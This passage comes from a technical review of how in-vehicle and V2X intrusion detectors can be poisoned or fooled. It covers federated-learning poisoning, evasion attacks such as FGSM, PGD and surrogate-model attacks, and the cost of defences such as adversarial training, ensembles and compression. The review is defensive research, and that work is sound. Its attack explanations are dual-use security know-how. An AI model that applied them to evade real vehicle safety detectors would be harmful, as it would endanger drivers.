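An even faster design, *HCA-IDS* (2026), takes 0.0037 ms per sample and uses about 1 MB of memory. The word "robust" in its title refers to consistent results across attack types and repeated tests, not to adversarial robustness. The data are again general network traffic, with no V2X messages.

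### Training a shared detector

A single vehicle sees only a small part of the traffic that a detector needs to learn. Sending all recordings to a central server would use a lot of bandwidth and reveal where people drive. Federated learning avoids this by sending models instead of data. The server distributes the current model, each vehicle trains it on its own recordings, and the vehicles return only the changes to the weights. The server then averages these changes and starts another round:

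new weights = old weights + Σ (nᵢ / N) × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the change from vehicle *i*, nᵢ is the number of examples it trained on, and *N* is the total number of examples.

A dishonest participant can poison the shared model by training on wrong labels or by sending a made-up change. Suppose ten vehicles have equal amounts of data, and nine of them want to raise a weight by 0.1. If the tenth sends −5, the average is −0.41, and the weight moves in the wrong direction for everyone. If the server trusts each vehicle's report of how much data it has, an attacker can gain more influence by exaggerating. An attacker may not need to participate at all, because a roadside unit that trains on the messages it receives can learn from false ones broadcast by a passing vehicle.

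Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme changes. The server can take each weight's median value (0.1 in this example) or discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another method compares whole updates and rejects those far from the rest.

None of these methods stops an attacker who stays within the normal range and pushes the model slightly in the same direction each round. They also fail if attackers control most of the participants, or use enough false identities to look like a majority. The methods can also penalise honest vehicles, because a lorry on mountain roads may produce updates that look as unusual as an attacker's.

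Robust averaging adds work mainly for the server. A network the size of Anwer and colleagues' detector, with 40 inputs, has about 6,800 weights, or 27 kB at four bytes each. Each vehicle downloads and uploads this amount once per round, with or without robust averaging. For 1,000 vehicles, finding medians by sorting takes roughly ten times as many operations as adding the values. Comparing every pair of updates takes about 3.4 billion subtractions, which a server can do in seconds.

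Robust averaging doesn't slow the detector in the vehicle, since the finished model is the same size. But it makes privacy harder to protect. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server can access only their sum, whereas a median requires the individual values. Combining this encryption with robust averaging takes additional cryptography and communication.

*A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Sazid, Abbas and Maric, 2026) proposes a version for roadside and other edge devices in which the server gives more weight to participants it rates as reliable. Its measurements come from models trained in one place on office-network traffic. The best of these, a random forest, made five errors on 45,143 test examples. This shows that the attacks in that dataset are easy to separate from normal traffic, but it doesn't test the proposed defence,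 because the experiment had no separate participants and no poisoned updates.

Using decision trees also complicates the averaging, because trees trained in different places don't have matching weights that a server could average, as it could with neural networks. The server could instead collect the trees into one large forest, but the detector would then grow with each contribution, and a dishonest participant could supply trees that vote for the wrong verdict.

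## What does it cost to make a detector harder to fool?

Adversarial training defends against evasion but adds work only before the manufacturer sells the car, so the finished detector is as small and fast as an ordinary one. Other defences run several models, simplify each input before classifying it, or add a second model to detect adversarial examples. These take extra time, memory and energy for every classification, on hardware that may have only 0.5 ms for each frame.

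### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss on the training data, whereas adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ D ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and the average is over all training examples *x* with their labels *y*. In the bracketed part, the attacker searches for the largest loss within the budget, and the defender chooses the weights that keep this loss small.

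Adversarial training alters each small batch of training examples with an attack such as PGD, then updates the model's weights to classify the altered examples correctly. Each update changes the model, so the attack has to run again for the next batch. Each of the attack's *K* steps needs one pass forward and back through the model to find the gradient, and the weight update needs another. Training therefore takes roughly *K* + 1 times as many passes as usual, or 11 times as many for a ten-step attack.

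The longer training is still practical for a small detector. In *An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks*, Li, Lin and Xiong (2020) trained a recurrent network with 76,417 weights on ordinary data in 83 seconds on a university computer cluster. Training for eleven times as long would take about 15 minutes. A manufacturer would have to repeat the training for each car model, because identifiers and payload layouts differ.

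Adversarial training can also make the detector worse at its ordinary task. For example, if a one-byte signal normally reads 60 and a forged one reads 100, an attacker who can change the byte by up to 51 units can make the forgery read 60 too. A model trained to flag every version of the forgery will also flag normal messages, unless other inputs distinguish them. Training against smaller changes avoids some of these false alarms but leaves the model less prepared for larger ones. The model may also learn to resist only the attack methods used in training.

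### Retraining with stored examples

Li and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply adversarial attacks to an in-vehicle network. Their detector reads ten-second windows of 20 decoded signals from the engine and steering units of a Kia Soul. In half of the windows, they replaced one second of data with random values from each signal's normal range. The detector found nearly all of these forgeries, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model could hide them using FGSM or BIM, with a success rate of more than 98%.

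Li and colleagues' defence keeps a store of adversarial examples. In each round, the software alters a batch of training examples and adds the results to the store. It then retrains the model on the original batch and an equal number of stored examples. Li and colleagues report more than 99% accuracy in detecting the two attacks after retraining, but the test set had only 189 windows, so a single error changes the accuracy by about half a percentage point. Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten seconds, so if the researchers divided the windows at random, most test windows overlapped heavily with training windows.

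In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) extended this method and tested it on the same amount of Kia Soul data. Their software stores an altered example only if the model's score for the correct verdict is below 0.5, so the model trains on examples it still gets wrong. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on different examples.

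| Adversarial examples in training | Clean data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% | 32% | 1% |
| FGSM | 97.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 63.7% |
| FGSM, difficult examples only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 25.3% |
| BIM, difficult examples only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93.2% |

Training on BIM gave almost complete protection against BIM but little against DeepFool, an attack not used in training. Selecting difficult examples raised accuracy under DeepFool from 25% to 93%. On clean data, at most about four more windows in the test set were misclassified.

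The best results probably overstate the protection. The FGSM and BIM attacks in the table limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs, and they fooled the undefended model only 63% and 68% of the time. The table omits versions that limit the largest single change, which succeeded 99% of the time. Dang and colleagues also add FGSM and BIM noise to the test inputs to disrupt the attacker's changes. Some of the improvement may come from this noise, and calculating it in a car would require extra passes through the model for every classification.

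Reusing stored examples makes training take less computation than the *K* + 1 rule suggests. In each round, Dang and colleagues alter 200 examples and then train for 30 epochs, or complete passes over the selected data. Altering the examples with a 20-step attack takes 4,000 gradient calculations, and training on 200 original and 200 stored examples takes 12,000, so the attack adds only a third to the computation. The disadvantage is that older stored examples were made to fool earlier versions of the model.

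### Detection and mitigation in milliseconds

Dang and colleagues' detector is part of a system that also blocks malicious messages. The system uses software-defined networking, in which a central controller sets the rules that switches follow when forwarding messages. The ECUs' messages pass through a switch, and when the detector finds an attack, the controller changes the rules so that the switch diverts the malicious messages to storage.

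The researchers measured the system on GENI, a testbed of networked research computers. Sending a message took 5.36 ms on average, detection 1.60 ms and mitigation 0.80 ms, for a total of 7.76 ms. They consider this fast enough because ECUs in the dataset typically send a message every 10 ms.

But several ECUs send messages at the same time. The recording contains 952,101 relevant frames in 1,904 seconds, or 500 a second. If the detector ran on every frame, it would have 2 ms for each and would be busy 80% of the time. It would be too slow for a whole bus carrying 2,000 frames a second.

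These times also don't measure how much the defense slows the detector. Retraining changes the weights' values but not their number, so an undefended version of the network should take just as long. Only the noise added to the inputs could make the defended version slower, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 1.60 ms includes the time to add it.

### CANEDERLI and its correction

In *CANEDERLI*, Marchiori and Conti (2024) compared two ways of using adversarial examples in training. They tested three small networks on recordings from the three cars in the Survival Analysis dataset. The first method, fine-tuning, continues training a finished model on adversarial examples. It works with any trained model, but they note that it can reduce performance on clean data. The second method trains on clean and altered versions of each batch from the beginning, and gradually raises the attack budget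 so that the attacks become stronger as the model improves. They report F1-scores of up to 0.941 for the second method.

Viti's master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, *Adapt or Get Schooled*, reports errors in the *CANEDERLI* code that make those scores hard to interpret. The attack software is written for inputs between 0 and 1 and forces its output into that range, but identifiers and frame lengths are much larger. It can also change a payload bit, which must be 0 or 1, to a fraction. Another part of the code converts hexadecimal identifiers to decimal by deleting the letters, so 1A2 and 1B2 would both become 12. An attacker couldn't send such messages on a real bus, so a model's resistance to them is weak evidence of protection in a car.

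Viti rewrote the method so that it alters only the payload bytes of malicious frames and rounds them to whole numbers at every step. The thesis calls this corrected version self-adaptive training because it generates adversarial examples using the model being trained. It also introduces teacher-guided training, which generates them using a separate model, the teacher, that has already been trained on ordinary data and stays fixed. Unlike in knowledge distillation, the new model isn't trained to copy the teacher's outputs.

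Both methods apply four attacks to each batch, two with one step and two with ten. That takes 22 gradient passes, and training on the clean batch and its four altered versions takes another five. Training could therefore need up to 27 times as many passes as usual, although only the malicious frames have to be altered. During training, the attacks can change each byte by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 units. The larger limit in Hossain and Moriano's tests was five units.

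The thesis compares three kinds of network on five cars. The simplest classifies each frame separately, while the convolutional and recurrent networks take 40 messages at a time as input. The table shows averages over the cars, and attack success is also averaged over the BIM, PGD and DeepFool attacks.

| Network | Training | F1-score on clean data | White-box attack success | Grey-box attack success |
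|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | Ordinary | 0.51 | 11% | 87% |
| Single-frame | Self-adaptive | 0.66 | 27% | 51% |
| Single-frame | Teacher-guided | 0.60 | 23% | 51% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.81 | 11% | 41% |
| Convolutional | Self-adaptive | 0.83 | 5% | 26% |
| Convolutional | Teacher-guided | 0.84 | 5% | 24% |
| Recurrent | Ordinary | 0.77 | 8% | 23% |
| Recurrent | Self-adaptive | 0.86 | 5% | 17% |
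| Recurrent | Teacher-guided | 0.86 | 4% | 21% |

The last two columns measure different things. White-box success is the share of correctly detected malicious inputs that the attack hid. The grey-box test uses only altered inputs that already fooled another model, and the rate is the share that also fool this one. The high grey-box rates therefore don't mean that an attacker does better with less knowledge.

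Both methods roughly halved white-box attack success for the convolutional and recurrent networks, and they reduced grey-box success for all three networks. The apparent increase in white-box success for the single-frame network arises at least partly because the averages cover different cars. The ordinary version detected no attacks on the Chevrolet Impala, so an attacker had no detections to evade, and the car is excluded from that version's average. The self-adaptive version detected a third of the Impala attacks on clean data but missed nearly all of that third once they were altered, which raised its average attack success.

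The Impala results also show a weakness of teacher-guided training. The new single-frame network detected nothing on this car, and neither had its teacher.

### Clean performance and false alarms

In the thesis, adversarial training improved performance on clean data on average. Viti suggests that the small changes to the training data prevented overfitting. But the recurrent network's average improved only because of the Impala, where ordinary training had gone badly and self-adaptive training reduced false alarms from 10,347 to 129. On the other four cars, the network's average F1-score fell slightly, from 0.868 to 0.861 with self-adaptive training and to 0.856 with teacher-guided training.

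False alarms increased sharply in some cases. On the Chevrolet Spark, the single-frame network with ordinary training missed 1,026 of 7,395 malicious frames and raised two false alarms on 73,197 normal ones. With self-adaptive training, it missed none but raised 1,568 false alarms, or about 43 a second at 2,000 frames a second. We would expect this if the altered forgeries overlapped with normal messages.

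For the convolutional network, false alarms increased in nine of ten comparisons, though sometimes by only one or two. The largest increase was on the Subaru Forester, where teacher-guided training raised the count from 131 to 1,257 in about 132,000 normal windows. The F1-score improved clearly, from 0.25 to 0.36, and the share of attacks detected rose from 14% to 23%, but the detector still misses most attacks and would give a driver almost ten times as many false alarms.

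Viti also found that the retrained models resisted larger changes better, but small changes could still fool them. Viti suggests training with a smaller budget or more attack steps. Adversarial examples prepared on a retrained model often worked better against other models. For the convolutional network, self-adaptive training raised the transfer rate from 30% to 56%. An attacker who extracted a hardened detector from one car might therefore gain a better surrogate for attacking other detectors, although fewer examples would fool the hardened detector in the first place.

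### Running several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so an attacker has to fool most of them. Without parallel hardware, running time grows in proportion to the number of models. Five copies of the network that Li and colleagues trained would take 1.5 MB at four bytes per weight, three quarters of the flash on the smallest automotive microcontroller that Crocioni and colleagues tested. Processor time would run out before flash, because a single autoencoder with less than a tenth as many weights as one of these networks already used almost all of that chip's processor time.

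Choosing a few models at random for each decision, as VehiGAN does, saves time but not memory, because the device still has to store every model. Combining models isn't guaranteed to help either, since bagging didn't reliably do so in Shah's V2X tests.

Results from other industries look better but don't establish how much computation the added robustness requires. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, by Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, describes an earlier ensemble of tree-based models and a convolutional network for industrial control systems. Trained on clean and adversarial examples, the ensemble detected attacks with 98% to 99% accuracy, but its developers tested only two types of attack. Meskini and colleagues warn that another ensemble, designed to detect electricity theft, may be too complex for real-time use and needs further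 testing.

### Simplifying the input

Preprocessing removes detail from an input to try to remove the attacker's changes too. The software can round values to a few levels, sort them into bins, or average them over time. It can then pass only the simplified input to the detector, or run the detector on both the original and simplified inputs and raise an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Running the detector on both needs little extra memory but at least doubles its running time.

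Meskini and colleagues tested seven such methods on records from electric-vehicle charging stations and sensor readings from a simulated clean room. Neither dataset contains CAN traffic, but their inputs are similar in size to Viti's, with six and 11 values compared with ten per frame. The researchers generated adversarial examples on a surrogate model and used them against six anomaly detectors.

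Comparing the two verdicts worked poorly on the charging data. The best combination of method and detector had an F1-score of 0.52 for recognising adversarial examples, and most scored below 0.25. On the clean-room data, rounding to 16 levels scored 0.79 with the tree-based model XGBoost but only 0.14 with a random forest, so a developer would have to find a suitable method for each detector.

Giving the detector only the simplified input usually made it worse. Under PGD, XGBoost's average F1-score fell from 0.76 on the original charging data to 0.27 after rounding to 16 levels. Rounding removes useful detail along with the attacker's changes, and it can enlarge a change. Rounding a byte to 16 evenly spaced levels turns 127 into 119 and 128 into 136, so a difference of 1 grows to 17.

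Averaging over time also causes a delay. The method in this comparison uses a three-second window centred on the current value, so a detector in a car would have to wait 1.5 seconds for the second half of the window. Meskini and colleagues rate the simplification methods as the least efficient of those they tested, though they don't publish separate running times for them.

### Looking for adversarial examples

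A separate check can test whether an input is an adversarial example, meaning one altered to fool the main detector. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest* (Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues, 2022) adds such a check to a random forest that several vehicles train together. Each vehicle trains part of the forest and records a digital fingerprint of it on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to change. The fingerprints reveal later tampering with the model but don't protect it against adversarial examples, which in some tests reduced the forest's accuracy from more than 97% to as little as 20%.

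The check compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference sample to test whether both could come from the same distribution. It reliably recognised adversarial examples in batches of 50 and 100, but it can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. At 2,000 frames a second, 100 frames take 50 ms to arrive. If the reference sample is equally large, the check must then compare 19,900 pairs of inputs to compute its main distance measure. Its significance level was 5%, so even if normal traffic never changed, it would wrongly flag about one batch in 20, or one every second at this rate.

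To classify messages one at a time instead of waiting for a batch, Aliyu and colleagues added the detected examples to the training data as a new class and retrained the forest. The retrained forest classified inputs with more than 96% accuracy, but it can't recognise a new kind of attack until the system has detected that attack and retrained the forest again.

Meskini and colleagues left such statistical tests out of their comparison, partly because they consider the tests impractical in real time. They instead trained a second model on clean and adversarial examples. The tree-based model CatBoost did best, with F1-scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data. A small neural network scored 0.85 to 0.92 on the charging data but only 0.62 to 0.66 on the clean-room data. Two methods that learned without adversarial examples, an isolation forest and a generative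 adversarial network, scored no higher than 0.42.

The second model needed little computing power. CatBoost and the neural network used about 2.5% to 3% of the processor and usually took less than 0.1 ms, although the neural network occasionally took much longer. If 0.1 ms is the time for one input, the check would use a fifth of the 0.5 ms available for each CAN bus frame. But the paper doesn't name the processor, and an automotive microcontroller would probably be slower.

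Meskini and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00004 kWh (144 joules) for energy use. This can't be the energy for a single classification, because using that much in the 0.1 ms a classification takes would require 1.4 million watts. The figure presumably covers a much longer run.

CatBoost also detected examples from attack methods it had not been trained on. However, all the attacks were gradient-based, and the researchers prepared them using a stand-in for only the main detector. An attacker who knew about the second model could look for changes that fool both.

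## Does shrinking a detector make it easier to fool?

Compression can make a model easier to fool, but the compression method matters about as much as the model's final size. In most tests, rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits changes its resistance to adversarial examples very little. Coarser rounding and heavy pruning can reduce resistance sharply, unless the developer uses adversarial examples during compression or limits how far errors can grow. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image recognition.

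### Arguments for and against small models

The main argument against small models is that they may lack capacity, the ability to represent complex decision boundaries. Suppose a straight line separates normal messages from malicious ones. If an attacker can move each message a short distance in any direction, the model must correctly classify every point the message could reach, and a straight line may cut through some of these regions. Mądry and colleagues argue that the boundary then has to bend around them, which takes a larger model.

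Rounding can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. Suppose a layer rounds its outputs to steps of 0.1. If the attacker shifts an output from 0.51 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. But a shift from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded output from 0.5 to 0.6, so a change of 0.02 grows to 0.1.

A change that is small at the input may also be large by the time it reaches the last layer. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, describe this growth with the Lipschitz constant *k*, the largest factor by which a layer can increase the distance between two inputs. For a network with *L* layers:

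k of the network ≤ k₁ × k₂ × … × k_L

If each of ten layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, the whole network may enlarge it by a factor of up to 58. Rounding might remove the original change in the first layer but could make the enlarged change even bigger in the last.

Another argument for small models is that having fewer weights leaves less room to overfit by memorising accidental details of the training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, point out that overfitting is a more serious problem in adversarial training than in ordinary training, so removing some weights might help.

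### Early tests on images

Mądry and colleagues tested the capacity argument on handwritten digits by repeatedly doubling the width of a network. They started with two convolutional layers of two and four filters, followed by 64 neurons. Small networks could learn to recognise unaltered digits, but after training against PGD they classified every image as the same digit. A network 16 times as wide as the first classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On the colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, even a widened network's accuracy fell from 87.3% without an attack to only 45.8% under one.

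Lin and colleagues then tested the effect of rounding on a CIFAR-10 network attacked with FGSM, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Rounding the activations to 5 bits barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.8% to 94.7%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 30.2%. Accuracy under attack was 19.0% at 4 bits and 8.5% at 2 bits. In measurements taken after the first layer, rounding to 3 bits reduced the attacker's changes up to a budget of about 3 units and enlarged them above that.

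Their remedy, defensive quantisation, adds a penalty to the training loss to limit how much each layer can enlarge a change:

loss = ordinary loss + (β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W leaves distances unchanged. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit network was 51.8% accurate under attack. A full-precision network with the same penalty reached 49.1%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than rounding. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

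Ye and colleagues combined adversarial training with pruning on the digit networks. The table shows accuracy on unaltered digits and then under PGD attack, with width relative to the smallest network.

| Width | Ordinary training | Adversarial training from scratch | Adversarial training, pruned from width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% / 0% | 11.4% / 11.4% | 97.3% / 92.2% |
| 2 | 98.7% / 0% | 11.4% / 11.4% | 98.3% / 93.9% |
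| 4 | 99.1% / 0% | 98.2% / 91.4% | 98.9% / 94.3% |
| 8 | 99.2% / 0% | 98.9% / 93.5% | – |

The 11.4% figure is the share of test images that show the digit 1, so the two smallest networks evidently labelled every image as a 1. Yet the pruned network of width 1 has the same structure and resists the attack well. Its size was therefore enough for the task, and the difficulty was finding suitable weights by training from scratch. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, and almost every run failed.

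The smallest network has about 13,000 weights, roughly twice as many as the autoencoder that Crocioni and colleagues ran on automotive microcontrollers. The networks pruned to widths 2 and 4 did slightly better under attack than the width-8 network trained from scratch, which fits the overfitting argument.

On harder images, smaller networks were still less accurate under attack. Ye and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 network to one-sixteenth of its width, and its accuracy under attack was 38.0%, compared with 49.3% for a full-width network. A network trained from scratch at the smaller width reached 34.4%.

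These networks had whole filters removed, whereas *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) mostly removed individual weights. The usual method deletes the weights closest to zero. HYDRA instead gives each weight a score, adjusts the scores to keep the loss on adversarial examples low, deletes the weights with the lowest scores, and trains the rest further. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, again first without an attack and then with one.

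| Weights removed | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Small network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% / 51.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy under attack by only 2.4 points. Rounding the pruned networks to 8 bits lowered it by less than another half point. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the tests with up to 1,000 attack steps and with attacks that need no gradients, and the pruned networks followed the same pattern as the unpruned ones.

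Pruning can even create resistance that the original network lacked. One network trained only on unaltered images classified none of the adversarial examples correctly. Researchers then used adversarial examples to choose half of its weights to delete. The pruned network classified 43.5% of the adversarial examples correctly without further training of the remaining weights.

Filter pruning suits an ordinary processor better than other kinds of pruning, but in tests by Sehwag and colleagues it reduced robustness far more than deleting 90% of individual weights did. Deleting half the filters lowered accuracy under attack from 51% to 38.0%, or to 34.7% with the usual method of choosing filters.

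*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, another early study, cites evidence that moderate pruning improves robustness but that keeping fewer than 5% of the weights makes a network fragile. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, also reports that compression can preserve robustness if developers account for it but may reduce it if they don't.

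### Gradient masking

A rounded model can appear robust because an attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. One cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, where the gradient is zero on each step and undefined at each jump.

Attackers who can't calculate the gradient can estimate it from two slightly different inputs:

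slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Suppose the output *f* changes in steps of 0.1 and *h* is 0.001. Usually both inputs give the same output, so the estimated slope is zero. If the inputs fall on either side of a jump, the estimate is 0.1 / 0.002 = 50, even if the underlying slope is gentle. Neither estimate helps much in finding an adversarial example.

Researchers can check for masking by creating adversarial examples on a full-precision copy of the model and trying them on the rounded one. Costa and Pinto (2024) did this in *David and Goliath* with image classifiers designed for microcontrollers. Before any attack, the full-precision model was 88.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the 8-bit version was 87.5% accurate. The table shows their accuracy under four attacks.

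| Attack | Full-precision model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, examples from the full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates gradients | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, a random search | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of attacks | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

The direct ZOO attack failed completely on the 8-bit model, leaving the images unchanged on average. Transferred examples reduced the model's accuracy far more than direct attacks using the same methods, and AutoAttack's transferred examples were nearly as effective against the 8-bit model as against the original. Testing only direct attacks could therefore mislead a developer into thinking that rounding had almost solved the problem.

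Costa and Pinto conclude that inputs lie further from the decision boundary in rounded models. They cite one attack, which searches along the boundary and needed changes about seven times as large to fool the 8-bit model (a Euclidean norm of 1.38 instead of 0.19). But AutoAttack's changes averaged only 0.17 and still fooled the 8-bit model on about nine images in ten. The boundary was therefore close to most images, and the first attack had probably failed to find the nearest point on it.

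DeepFool's poor transfer doesn't show that the boundary is further away either, because examples that barely cross one model's boundary often fail to fool another model.

Adversarial training mostly still worked after models were rounded to lower precision. In Costa and Pinto's tests, any defence that protected a full-precision model also protected that model's 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They counted a model as protected if an attack reduced its accuracy by less than 20 percentage points.

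### Recent tests of quantised models

An attacker may not need the original full-precision model. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has temporary access to a device and can see its decisions, but not its weights or confidence scores. They trained a surrogate model on the device's decisions for 50,000 images, and it agreed with the 8-bit model on about 83% of images. Collecting those decisions would take half an hour to 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller.

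Adversarial examples from the surrogate reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit model and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the full-precision model. The similarity of these results suggests that both models share the same weakness, and that earlier attacks had trouble finding it in the 8-bit model. Huckelberry and colleagues instead say that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their attack could also change each pixel by about three times as much as the Square attack in the table above, so its advantage over direct attacks isn't due to the method alone.

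The method was weaker on a two-class task, deciding whether an image contains a person, where it reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4% at worst. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that two-class models are harder to fool because they have a single decision boundary. If so, detectors that classify messages only as normal or malicious would also be harder to fool. But on the same task, Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack examples reduced an 8-bit model's accuracy to 2.2%. The surrogates used in the weaker attack were only about 70% accurate on this task, which may explain the difference.

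A test on brain signals also found little difference between compressed and uncompressed models. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) compared a full-precision network with a version pruned by half and two 8-bit versions. They simulated the rounding in a way that let them calculate gradients, and the simulation agreed with the real 8-bit software in 95% to 98% of cases. Under PGD, all four versions were 22% to 24% accurate, which is about as good as guessing among the dataset's four classes.

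Below 8 bits, the result depends more on the size of the attacker's change. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit image models were more accurate than full-precision ones under small changes, but their accuracy fell faster as the changes grew. We would expect this if rounding absorbs small changes and enlarges bigger ones. Coarse rounding gave little protection against adversarial patches, which make large changes to a small area of an image.

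### Small decision trees for network traffic

There is also evidence from intrusion detection that shrinking a model need not make it easier to fool. In *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026) divide the task into parts and train a small decision tree for each. They report models up to 257 times smaller than a random forest and at least as resistant to attack.

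Their method groups traffic classes that look alike. It builds a data-compression model for each class and measures how short each model can make a given payload. These lengths form a fingerprint, and classes with correlated fingerprints go into the same group. In use, one model sends each message to a group, and that group's decision tree chooses the final class. If dividing the task doesn't help, the method trains one tree for all classes.

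The table compares the method with a random forest on four datasets. VNAT consists of ordinary application traffic, so it tests traffic classification rather than attack detection.

| Dataset | Forest | Small trees | Reduction in size | F1-score, forest | F1-score, small trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 85.6 MB | 2.5 MB | 34 times | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 5,258 MB | 125 MB | 42 times | 0.701 | 0.735 |
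| IoT | 46.6 MB | 0.18 MB | 257 times | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| VNAT | 1,236 MB | 15 MB | 82 times | 0.730 | 0.770 |

On the IoT dataset, the method created no groups and trained a single tree with about 250 nodes, so the 257-fold reduction comes from comparing one tree with a forest, not from dividing the task. On the other datasets, Zhou and colleagues don't compare their method with a single tree for the whole task, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from the division.

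The models are also small only in comparison with a very large forest. Only the IoT tree would fit in the 2 MB of flash on the smallest automotive microcontroller that Crocioni and colleagues tested, and two of the four models exceed the 10 MB on the largest. CAN payloads are much shorter than the 1,500 bytes in these datasets, so trees for CAN could be smaller. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on an Intel Xeon workstation processor and report training times, but not the time or energy per classification.

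The robustness test used the Cube attack, which changes random groups of inputs and needs no gradients. Every model's F1-score dropped substantially. The small trees did as well as or better than the other models on all four datasets, even though the test was harder on them in one respect, because the attacker could first try to send a message to the wrong group and then attack the tree itself.

In other respects, the evidence is weak. Zhou and colleagues show the results only in a chart, and only for the smaller of two budgets, 1.2. They don't specify the scale. If the payload bytes run from 0 to 255, an attacker could change each by only about one unit, but if they were scaled to between 0 and 1, the budget would exceed the entire range.

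They also don't describe any rules for keeping the altered traffic valid, such as leaving the protocol unchanged. The small trees had higher F1-scores than the forest before the attack, so a higher score afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that they lost less.

A random search may miss weaknesses that an attack designed for trees would find. In Aloraini and Javed's tests on CAN data, such an attack caused a decision tree to raise far more false alarms than PGD did. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing with attacks designed for each model. Their results cast doubt on whether a large forest is always safer than a few small trees, but they don't show that small trees are robust.

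Pruning can also cause an intrusion detector to make errors on traffic that no one has altered to fool it. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes detectors for internet-connected devices that misclassified some types of unaltered traffic after pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer. An attacker could benefit from such errors without knowing anything about the model. Researchers therefore need to count a pruned detector's errors on unaltered traffic before testing it under attack. Otherwise, they may mistake damage from pruning for a loss of robustness.

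### How far do these results apply to CAN?

None of these studies attacked the same CAN detector before and after compression. Comparisons between different in-vehicle models, such as those by Longari and colleagues and by Hossain and Moriano, showed no consistent link between size and robustness. Of the findings on image models, gradient masking probably applies best to CAN detectors, because it results from rounding and not from the type of data. A developer who attacks an 8-bit CAN detector directly and finds no weakness should repeat the test with adversarial examples generated on the full-precision version.

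Absorbing small changes may help less on CAN. Some detectors read each payload bit as a separate input, and rounding the inputs can't absorb a flipped bit, although rounding in later layers might. An attacker on a CAN bus also doesn't need to keep changes too small for a person to notice, and coarsely rounded image models did worst against large changes.

Pruning results from large image networks may be too optimistic for CAN detectors. The unpruned network in the HYDRA table has roughly 15 million weights, so removing 99% of them still leaves about 150,000. The autoencoder in *Deep Defence on Wheels* has 47,425 parameters before any pruning. Smaller networks have fewer weights to spare, and when Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of the weights from a small network for reading house numbers, it gave the same answer for every image. However, telling normal frames from malicious ones may need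 less capacity than recognising photographs.

Ye and colleagues' digit networks are closer in size to CAN detectors. If their result holds for CAN, a manufacturer would do better to train a larger detector on adversarial examples and then prune it than to train a small one directly. The extra work would all happen before the detector is installed.

The image studies also tested only classifiers. Developers may have to reset an anomaly detector's alarm threshold after compression, so a lower detection rate under attack could come from the new threshold, the rounded weights or both.

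Accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to how compression affects robustness. Khandelwal and Shreejith chose a 4-bit network for SecCAN, the detector inside a CAN controller, because it had the best validation accuracy. Validation accuracy would not have revealed the problem in Lin and colleagues' 5-bit image network, which lost 0.1 points of accuracy on unaltered images and 9.1 points under attack.

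## Why do most studies improve only robustness or only efficiency?

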